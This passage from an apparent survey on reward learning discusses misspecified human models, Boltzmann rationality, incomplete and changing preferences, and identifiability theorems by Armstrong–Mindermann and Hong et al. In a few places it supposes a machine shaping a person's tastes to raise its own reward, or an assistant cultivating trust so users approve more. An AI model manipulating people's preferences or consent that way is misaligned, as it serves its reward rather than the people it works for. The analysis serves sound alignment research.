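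Someone who records the temperature of the drinks can find the error quickly. The fitted model treats each choice as independent of temperature, so if the coffee was hot on seven days out of ten, the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 450 to the person taking the hot drink every time. But somebody has to think of temperature first, and nothing in the drinks log would lead them to.

If the machine also makes the drinks, its actions can hide the evidence that its hypotheses are wrong. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's analysis to learners whose actions affect the data. For these learners, the closest hypothesis depends on what they have been doing. A machine that believes the person likes coffee might brew the coffee last so that it is fresh. The coffee is then hot every morning and the person takes it every morning, so the fitted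 β rises.

### Low apparent rationality as a warning

A low β can be a reason to suspect that a feature is missing, even if nobody knows which one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this idea in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, where a robot infers β together with the reward weights θ. If some θ explains the person's behaviour well, the posterior favours that θ with a high β. If no θ explains it well, the posterior favours a low β, and the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input. Bobu and colleagues keep the weight vector at a fixed length because doubling all the weights and halving β gives exactly the same predictions, so the size of β would otherwise mean nothing.

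In the first of three studies, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: motion efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
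| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | A low β for every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some demonstrations, a confident but false belief that the person cared about the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all twelve together |

The second row is the successful case. In the third row, some routes that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot had an explanation that fit well but was wrong. In the fourth, the formula for the table feature rewards lowering the cup to the table at once and sliding it along, but people lowered it gradually, so their behaviour looked noisy although the robot had the right feature. β can therefore be low even when the robot has the right feature, and high even when it doesn't.

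The second study used single pushes from twelve other people instead of full demonstrations. The robot compared the effort in each push with the effort in the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. For example, if the robot has no feature for a cup's tilt, someone who twists the arm to straighten the cup looks like someone clumsily trying to lower it. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to correct.

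In the third study, twelve people corrected the robot while it was learning. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed. When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly. Participants also noticed less unintended learning when β was estimated, but they did not report that the robot did the task more as they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push that its features can't explain avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

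Bobu and colleagues needed examples in which they knew whether the robot had the right feature, so that they could learn what a suspiciously low β looks like. To get these, they told people what to correct and then varied the robot's list of features. A builder could do the same by deleting known features one at a time, but it is harder to say whether β falls in the same way for a feature that nobody has thought of.

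Bobu and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. First, the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong human model, since either lowers β. In the office, a person who follows the heat would produce a β of 0.85, but so would a coffee lover who isn't paying attention. Second, a richer hypothesis space weakens the test, because some candidate will usually explain any one demonstration fairly well, and only a lot of varied data can rule them all out. This is awkward because builders who worry about missing features will tend to use richer spaces.

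### Asking about features and teaching new ones

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where τ is a demonstration and φᵢ(τ) is its value on feature i. When βᵢ is close to zero, every value of the weight θᵢ fits the data equally well. People who pass a laptop at all sorts of distances may not care about it, or they may have been busy keeping the cup level. The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and says, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. In simulation, this worked better than asking about features at random.

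The evidence from people is more limited. Twelve participants gave extra demonstrations to a real robot arm, sometimes after a message naming the relevant feature. The extra demonstrations slightly improved the learned reward when participants received the message and slightly worsened it when they didn't. But the message always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find it. The main comparison also gave the named feature special weight only when there was a message. When Merker and colleagues used that weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

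The robot is also limited to asking about features on a list of candidates, which Merker and colleagues assume it has. In one test the list had eight entries, and a language model picked out those that a typical person would consider necessary. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which also deals with features that people have not made clear, starts from a given list too. These methods address listed features that nobody demonstrated properly. They would not find a feature missing from the list, such as the temperature of the coffee.

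A new feature has to come from outside the model. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a person teaches one directly. To teach "above the laptop", the person moves the robot's arm a few times from over the laptop to well away from it, and a neural network learns a quantity that falls along each path. People without robotics experience could do this in an online simulation, though the benefits for the final reward were less clear when their paths were noisy. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can explain the change.

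### Why the posterior never answers "none of these"

Anyone who read the robot's list of three features before the first demonstration could have pointed out that it omitted the person's body. Critics can identify what is missing from a written hypothesis space much more easily than from a neural network that learns its own features.

No calculation inside the model will show that the true preferences are missing from the listed candidates. Posterior probabilities add up to one over those candidates, so "none of these" always gets zero. Even a low β serves as a warning only if a person or program outside the model compares it with a threshold.

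One natural response is to add a catch-all candidate to the list, but the designer then has to specify what it predicts. For the office machine, it could be "takes coffee on some fixed share of days, with every share equally likely". After fifty days with 35 coffees, the catch-all beats "likes coffee" with β = 2 by about 50 to 1, which reveals that "likes coffee" predicts the wrong frequency. This advantage disappears if the designer lets β fall to 0.85. Like the other candidates, the catch-all doesn't include temperature. It also contains no rewards, so the machine can't use it to decide what to order.

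The same goes for errors outside the hypothesis space altogether, such as the sign error in Carey's counterexample.

### People who cannot rank their options

A longer list might fix a missing feature, but a more basic objection is that the candidates are the wrong kind of thing. Each one is a reward function, so it ranks one of any two outcomes above the other or ranks them exactly equal. Philosophers and economists call such preferences complete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people's preferences are often incomplete, because some of the values behind them have no common measure.

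Someone has to choose between a job abroad and staying near an ageing parent. Asked on different days, they give each answer about half the time. Under a Boltzmann model with any β above zero, these answers imply that the two options are worth the same. If the employer then adds one percent to the salary, the job becomes worth slightly more under the model, and a machine that maximises expected reward recommends leaving. Most people in this position would find that absurd. The raise is welcome, but it doesn't settle the choice, because the options were hard to compare rather than equal in value.

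In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person in an assistance game who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the machine, since they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. Developers routinely create this situation when they ask people which of two language model answers is better and don't let them say that they can't compare the two.

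The mistake also affects the off switch. In the earlier example, the machine deferred over a narrower range of priors when it assumed a higher error rate for the person. A machine that mistakes a hard choice for a careless one will therefore estimate less benefit from letting the person decide, though hard choices may be the ones people most want to make themselves.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. If so, there may be no number for the parent or the job until somebody asks, and the way they ask may help determine the answer. A posterior that narrows with more questions would then be misleading, because it is computed as if each answer measured a quantity that already existed.

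### Preferences that change, and machines that change them

Using a single θ for the whole record also assumes that people's preferences stay the same throughout. Some of what looks like a change in preferences may only be learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer's true reward function stays fixed while their estimate of it changes.

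What a machine can recover depends on how the viewer learns. If we know only that the viewer's average regret shrinks to zero, the machine can learn which option is best by predicting whatever the viewer chose last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more under this assumption. A viewer who has settled on thrillers no longer shows how much worse comedies are, so the machine may be unable to work out what to suggest when there are no thrillers left. If we make the stronger assumption that the viewer follows a Boltzmann model whose estimates converge on the true rewards, the machine can recover the rewards themselves, up to a fixed normalisation, from how often the viewer picks each option.

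None of this covers a viewer whose taste really changes. That viewer could leave the same viewing record as one who discovers that they like thrillers, but the difference matters for what the machine should do, because only the second viewer was mistaken about comedies before.

The machine may also cause the change. Suppose a tea drinker gets 1 unit of reward a day from tea and nothing from coffee, but twenty days of coffee would turn them into a coffee drinker who gets 2 units a day from it. Over a hundred days, serving tea yields 100 units, while serving coffee yields nothing for twenty days and then 160 units. A machine that measures each day's satisfaction by that day's preferences will serve coffee, even though the coffee is worth nothing by the person's original preferences. Better learning wouldn't help, because the machine already has complete information about the person's tastes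 and how coffee changes them, but somebody still has to decide which tastes count.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes a subtler version. An assistant learns to get a user's consent, which at first means explicit approval, before it takes important actions. Over time the user comes to trust the assistant, partly because trusting users are easier to help, and approves things they would have refused before. The assistant still gets approval every time, but a fixed rule requiring explicit approval can't show whether that approval is still worth as much as the designers thought.

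### Whether choices show values

Another objection is that choices are the wrong evidence for values even when preferences are complete and stable. Spizzirri points out that one recorded choice may express a moral commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence what the AI does later. Somebody has to add a judgement about what matters to decide which of these should guide the AI. On this view, even the assumption that people have a utility function is such a judgement, although it looks like a technical convenience.

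The field seems to make this assumption without much discussion. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The sample probably overstates this somewhat, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers citing four well-known works on training AI systems with human feedback, and researchers who cite those are likely to work with preferences. Still, it is striking that so few of these influential papers define values.

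### Widening the model or narrowing its use

One response is to include incomplete preferences in the hypothesis space. Benavoli and colleagues drop the completeness assumption from their model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists several formats, including partial orders, which rank only some pairs of options, and utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. With intervals, the job abroad might be worth between 3 and 7 and staying between 4 and 6. The machine treats one option as better only if its whole interval lies above the other's. If a raise moves the job to between 3.1 and 7.1, the intervals still overlap, so the machine, like the person, still ranks neither option above the other.

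Benavoli and colleagues also want to allow absolute priorities. With ordinary rewards, a large enough gain on a task can always outweigh an order to shut down. They propose comparing plans first by whether they respect the order, and by task performance only to break ties. In a small problem, a very large penalty for ignoring the order would have the same effect. But if a plan has only a tiny chance of ignoring the order, a large enough gain can still outweigh any finite penalty.

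Spizzirri objects that models with incomplete preferences only postpone the problem, because the machine eventually has to act. If it can't rank two options, it must apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking doesn't scale. This objection seems right for a system that moderates millions of posts a day. It is less persuasive for the job abroad, where the machine should plainly ask the person. The wider model at least separates cases in which the machine should ask from those in which the person is merely inconsistent.

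However, if the intervals are wide enough, every pair of options is incomparable and the model fits any choice. It therefore predicts nothing, much like a Boltzmann model with β at zero. An auditor would want to know what evidence could have narrowed the intervals.

Letting θ change over time is another way to widen the model. The designer could give the office worker a 1 percent chance each night of switching from one taste to the other. Old evidence then counts for less, and the odds for "likes coffee" never rise above about 630 to 1, however long the machine watches. After a long run of coffee, three tea days in a row raise the probability of "likes tea" to 84 percent. The machine now attributes the tea days to a change in taste instead of absent-mindedness, but its hypotheses still leave out temperature. The 1 percent is also a new assumption, and the example of the tea drinker who could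 be turned into a coffee drinker shows that even a correct rate of change doesn't determine whose tastes the machine should serve.

The remaining option is to keep the simple model and admit that it is a simplification. The critics allow this in some cases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. For broader assistants, it would replace preferences with standards suited to the assistant's role. Spizzirri thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside.

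A route planner that weighs a driver's time against tolls fits both descriptions fairly well, and its builder can say so in the documentation. If the company later uses the same reward function to decide which neighbourhoods get the through traffic, the people affected are no longer weighing their own time and money. An auditor can object to that from the documentation, without any driving data.

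## Why behaviour alone cannot confirm a human model

Even a complete list of features would leave open whether the human model is right. When the robot in Bobu and colleagues' study inferred a low β, it couldn't distinguish a missing feature from a mistaken model of how people act. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this problem. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner, which corresponds to the human model, is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including habits, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce them.

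### A driver who always takes the motorway

Suppose a driver takes the motorway home every day. It is the quicker road on Sundays, but on weekdays it jams and a quieter road would be quicker. Friends think the driver wants to get home quickly but forgets about the jams. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this explanation combines a reward function that gives 1 to the quicker road and 0 to the slower one with a planner that treats every day as a Sunday. Four other explanations predict the same trips.

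| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | What a machine serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| The quicker road | Takes the road that scores best on a Sunday, every day | Quiet road on weekdays, motorway on Sundays |
| Nothing (every reward is zero) | Takes the motorway whatever the rewards are | No reason to prefer either road |
| The motorway for its own sake | Takes the option with the highest reward | Motorway every day |
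| To avoid the motorway | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Quiet road every day |
| The slower road | Takes the road that scores worst on a Sunday, every day | Motorway on weekdays, quiet road on Sundays |

The three middle rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs: an indifferent planner with no reward, a greedy planner, and an anti-greedy planner with the reward reversed. Anyone can build them from any behaviour. The greedy pair, for example, assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The last row reverses both the planner and the reward in the friends' explanation. Together, the five explanations lead to recommendations for every possible combination of roads.

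Observing more trips would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the degenerate pairs still fit. If roadworks closed the motorway and the driver took the quiet road, the greedy explanation would assign that trip a reward of 1 too. Asking the driver doesn't settle it either, because saying "I wanted to get home quickly" is another action the driver may find rewarding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a similar example in which someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps they like apples more, or perhaps they value buying fruit in exactly that sequence.

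For any behaviour, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and still produces that behaviour, so we can pair the planner with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues on how much a machine can lose by not knowing the reward function. Whatever the machine does, some reward function would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. With one choice between two roads and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to at most 1, and no other rule has a better worst case.

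### Why simplicity does not rescue the friends' explanation

The degenerate explanations look contrived, and scientists usually dismiss contrived hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A simplicity prior might give each planner–reward pair a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so that each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

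Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" turns it into a program for the behaviour itself. A further instruction wraps that behaviour in an indifferent planner and attaches a reward of zero. For every pair (p, R) that fits, therefore,

K(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the added instructions, which stays the same however complicated the person is. Similar steps produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The degenerate pairs can never be much longer than the friends' explanation, but the friends' explanation may be much longer than they are. If it is 100 bits longer, it starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against it, and no trip can improve them because all the pairs predict the same trips.

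Reversing both parts of an explanation adds even less to its length, since it takes only two minus signs. Control engineers do something similar when they describe a person as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. This is harmless until a machine maximises that cost. The minus signs may add a few bits, and ten bits would put the odds against the reversed pair at about 1,000 to 1. But the mathematics does not guarantee that the version we would endorse is the shorter one.

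Armstrong and Mindermann try several fixes. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because a zero reward is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's fails because the greedy planner is so simple. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would still allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

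### How much of this is proved

We can prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, and that the three degenerate pairs fit, without choosing a programming language, but the claims about simplicity depend on that choice. In a language where the single symbol "0" stands for the friends' explanation, that explanation is the simplest of all. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their simplicity results only for "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate pairs are short, though how short they must be is a matter of intuition.

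They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation we would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. A sensible account of a person has to specify how bad each of their mistakes is in every situation, whereas under the indifferent and greedy pairs the person never makes a mistake. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour, without finding one.

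The formal argument was the weakest part of the paper Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS, which published it in 2018. A reviewer objected that the argument rested on a strong and unjustified assumption about complexity, but was largely satisfied by their reply. The same reviewer thought the worst-case loss result added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

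The arguments for the conjecture still seem incomplete. They show that a sensible account of a person is complex, but the person's behaviour is complex too, so they would also need to show that a shorter program can produce it. If people's brains contained something like a reward function and a planner, the sensible account might be the shortest program, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Physics also has contrived explanations, such as a law that lists every event, and preferring simpler ones seems to work well enough for physicists. However, physicists can often settle for good predictions. A machine that acts for the driver must also correctly distinguish what the driver wants from the driver's mistakes, and the degenerate pairs predict behaviour perfectly without doing this.

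### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy π given a reward function R is

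P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners p. The observer has no human model until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners. A builder who uses Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β has put all of that probability on a single planner.

A good fit to behaviour doesn't show that a human model is right. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that fits behaviour perfectly under the Boltzmann formula. If the driver takes the motorway on 90 percent of days, rewards of −0.11 for the motorway and −2.30 for the quiet road reproduce this with β at 1. The model becomes testable only if someone restricts the reward function. Laidlaw and colleagues could compare human models in Minecraft because the rules of their game set the reward in advance.

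Rawat and Rust describe a disagreement between two fields that use the same formula. For a driver who takes the motorway on 90 percent of days and a quiet road on the rest, economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices would assume that the driver acts optimally on information the observer lacks, such as an errand on the quiet road. The literature on inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the driver directly prefers to vary their actions, and many users of the Boltzmann model treat the unusual trips as mistakes. If the trips are mistakes, a machine that always took the motorway would prevent some of them, but it would make the driver miss errands if the economists are right. The frequency of the trips isn't enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

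Fixing the human model removes much of the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, for Boltzmann-type behaviour with a known environment and discount factor, behaviour determines the reward up to a known family of adjustments that leave the person's behaviour unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what remains ambiguous under each of the standard human models and how far a model can be from the truth before the inference fails.

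Even a correct human model may not be enough. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah describes someone who would rather have two chocolates in 31 days than one in 30, but who, after 30 days, takes one chocolate at once instead of waiting a day for two. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount in ways like this, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the right policy. Someone also has to decide whether the earlier plan or the later choice shows what the person wants.

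*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a prior over preferences is of little use without a "bridging law", its term for the link between behaviour and wants. If the law is that people know what they want and pursue it with some noise, a machine might foresee that a person given heroin will ask for more, and conclude that the person wants heroin. Shah replied in the comments that the best policy in an assistance game wouldn't deliberately rig its own learning in this way. He accepted that it could still learn the wrong thing without any rigging, so the bridging law matters on either view.

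### Learning people's mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, investigated how few assumptions a machine needs. Their demonstrators were simulated agents moving through random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, discounted future rewards hyperbolically, or over- or underestimated the risk of slipping off course. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network had to learn the planner from 8,000 demonstrated policies.

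In every version of the method, Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the true rewards were known for 7,000 of the tasks, leaving the other 1,000 to be inferred, or that demonstrators were close to optimal. They implemented the second option by training the network to imitate an optimal agent before showing it any demonstrations. To score each method, they planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward the plans earned.

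| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, from a near-optimal start | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the near-optimal start, the learned planner and rewards together predicted actions on new maps better than the other methods. For the optimal demonstrator, they predicted 72 percent of actions correctly, compared with 64 percent with that start. But the rewards were useless on their own, so an auditor who ranked these systems by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the worst one.

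The two learning methods that worked had only modest success. For the optimal demonstrator they scored about 86 or 87 percent, while an exact planning algorithm that assumed optimality scored 98. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That seems fair for noise-free demonstrators, where the exact algorithm scored higher even when the demonstrator was biased. With some noisy demonstrators, however, the exact algorithm scored only 9 percent. These experiments don't show how the methods would do with people, whose biases may differ from one task to the next.

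Filan mentions a trick from experimental economics for approximating known rewards in practice. Researchers pay participants in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does. They still have to assume that participants want to win and value a chance of winning in proportion to its size.

### Short assumptions, shared assumptions and regret

Normative assumptions can be short. In the motorway example, "the driver does not work against their own wants" excludes the anti-greedy explanation and the reversed one, and "the driver wants something" excludes the indifferent one. That leaves the forgetful driver and the motorway lover. Adding "the driver dislikes sitting in jams" decides between them, but this assumption almost states the preference we are trying to infer.

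In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) hopes that a few labelled examples of preferences and biases might be enough for a machine to grasp the distinction, after which it could learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. Almost everyone calls this a bias, but Armstrong argues that it is formally very close to a taste. A machine could therefore sort the labelled examples correctly and still misclassify new ones. Language models can now discuss such biases fluently, which favours the optimistic scenario but doesn't show that they would classify unfamiliar cases as we would.

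A further reply is that people often judge one another irrational, and often agree when they do. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Agreement makes a normative assumption easier to defend, and a survey can measure how much people agree. They are likely to agree most in easy cases such as the social security numbers, and less about someone who works long hours but says they would like more time at home.

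People's regrets and considered judgements can also help. If the driver says in the jam, "I should have taken the other road", that counts against the model in which the driver loves the motorway, but only if we assume that expressions of regret usually reveal what people want. Without that assumption, the remark is just more behaviour. The assumption also needs exceptions, since a guest who praises a dull dinner may only be polite. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. If both reflect the same wants but different biases, any differences between them point to biases. This would probably leave fewer cases to label by hand, but approval has its own biases.

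Even looking inside a person requires assumptions to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, but only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist would need a further assumption about which activity counts as wanting.

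### What is left for an auditor

If normative assumptions partly define what the machine is meant to infer, its builders need to write them down. Two builders can watch the same driver, make no factual error and infer opposite preferences. Unless both have stated their assumptions, nobody can see why they differ. Shah and colleagues' near-optimal start contains an assumption that is not properly stated. Filan points out that the strength of this assumption depends on how long the network trains and how large its steps are, so even its builders could not easily say how rational they had assumed people to be.

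The same result limits what an auditor can do with the written assumption, which meets four of the five conditions for an audit but fails the requirement that data could show it to be false. Spizzirri argues on similar grounds that adopting a normative framework and estimating its parameters from data only moves the gap between "is" and "ought". That seems right, but writing the assumption down shows where the gap is, which makes it easier to argue about.

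Most human models also contain both normative and factual claims, which an auditor can separate. "The driver forgets the jams" implies that the driver expects a short trip. If drivers say before leaving that they expect to take 20 minutes and then take 40, that is good evidence of a false belief, assuming they answered sincerely. It doesn't establish that they would give up the motorway to save those 20 minutes, because someone who enjoys driving on it may not.

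Current work on language models also has to separate people's preferences from their biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering the rationality parameter β for comparisons that cognitive biases are likely to distort, so that those comparisons count for less. Researchers can measure whether people prefer confident answers, but someone has to decide whether that preference is a bias or a taste. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate what people value from what they pay attention to.

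An auditor can still work out how much a disputed assumption matters by running the system under each rival explanation. If they all lead to the same action, the dispute doesn't need to be settled yet. In the motorway example they lead to different actions, so someone has to choose, and the driver has a better claim to do so than the builder or the auditor. The builder would then have to write down that the driver's judgement counts, and specify whether it still counts when the driver is late and annoyed.

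## How far a small error in the human model moves the inferred reward

The human model will only approximate how people behave, however carefully someone chooses the normative assumptions. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward function, builders can expect a more accurate reward function as they improve the model. But if a small error can ruin the inference, even a very good model guarantees little. Two groups of researchers have proved theorems on this question, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict.

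### When a nearly correct model is enough

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study a machine that has no prior and picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed behaviour most probable. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

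Their Theorem 2, which covers actions on a continuous scale such as thermostat settings, is discouraging. For any model and any data, we can describe a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half its largest possible value.

For example, a machine sees one thermostat setting, 24.137 degrees. Its model gives this setting a probability density of 0.2 per degree for people who like warm rooms and 0.01 for people who like cool ones. The person likes cool rooms and behaves as the model predicts, except that they oddly favor a range one thousandth of a degree wide around 24.137, where the density is 0.21. The divergence is only about 0.0004, yet the machine infers that the person likes warmth. But this person would choose a setting in that range only about once in 5,000 times. The proof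 starts from the data and then constructs a person to match, and Hong and colleagues consider such a match unlikely in practice.

Theorem 3 is more encouraging. Write θ̃ for the inferred parameters and θ* for the true ones. Then, on average over the data the person might produce,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(person‖model)]

The divergence on the right is averaged over the situations the person encounters, with both the person and the model evaluated at the true θ*. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. The curve then has a single peak, and the fit worsens at an increasing rate as θ moves away from it in either direction.

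Hong and colleagues illustrate this with ice cream flavours. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They also give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up from the centre is the best move when the reward parameter θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up might have a θ near either end of the range from 0 to 10, and a slight error in the human model can move the estimate from one end to the other.

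The bound holds because, with plenty of data, the true parameters fit the behaviour worse than the machine's estimate by no more than the divergence. Log-concavity makes the fit fall off quickly away from the estimate, so the true parameters can't be far from it. The theorem assumes log-concavity for both the person and the model, but with unlimited data this argument needs it only for the model, so an auditor can work out c from the model's written formula.

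The size of c matters a good deal. Let θ be how much more road A is worth to a driver than road B, and set β to 2. If θ lies between −1 and 1, c is 0.42. The model predicts that a driver with a θ of 1 will take road A on 88 percent of days. Suppose the driver takes it on 82 percent instead. The divergence is then 0.016, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.27 in θ. The machine infers a θ of 0.76, an error of 0.24.

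If θ can be as large as 3, c drops to about 0.01, because the strength of a preference is hardest to estimate when people almost always act on it. A driver with a θ of 3 should take A on 99.75 percent of days. If the driver takes it on 99 percent instead, the divergence is only 0.006, but the machine infers a θ of 2.3, an error of 0.7.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular mistakes. A discount factor is the number by which a person multiplies a reward for each step they have to wait for it. If the person's factor is γ* and the model's is γ̃, the divergence is at most

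2|A|·Rmax·|γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax the largest reward. The grid worlds in their experiments have five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a person whose factor is 0.97, the bound is 500, which is useless when the unknown parameter lies between 1 and 4 and its squared error can't exceed 9. The formula shows that the guarantee improves in proportion as the mistake shrinks, but the evidence that ordinary mistakes do little harm has to come from the experiments.

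### Experiments with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues simulated people moving through three grids, each eight squares by four. A simulated person could walk to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and could fall into lava on the way. On 30 percent of moves, they slipped in an unintended direction. The machine had to infer the value of the goal. The researchers made some simulated people overconfident in their control over slipping and others too short-sighted. In all three grids, a small divergence between the assumed and true human models went with a small error in the inferred value.

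The result was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how much power it takes to move sideways, and others were still learning the game.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and used it in place of a person whose goal the machine had to infer. They started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitator. As the model improved, the error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps.

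This is good evidence that ordinary mistakes in the human model needn't be disastrous. But each experiment had only one unknown number, so the machine could estimate it too high or too low but could not confuse one kind of preference with another. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single θ fits the data best. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

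### Comparing reward functions by how they rank policies

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the inferred reward function leads to the same decisions as the true one. In their strictest test, the two must rank all policies in the same order. They prove that this happens exactly when the two reward functions differ only by a combination of three adjustments:

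- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- potential shaping, which pays some reward early and takes it back later, so that every policy's total changes by the same amount
- redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same

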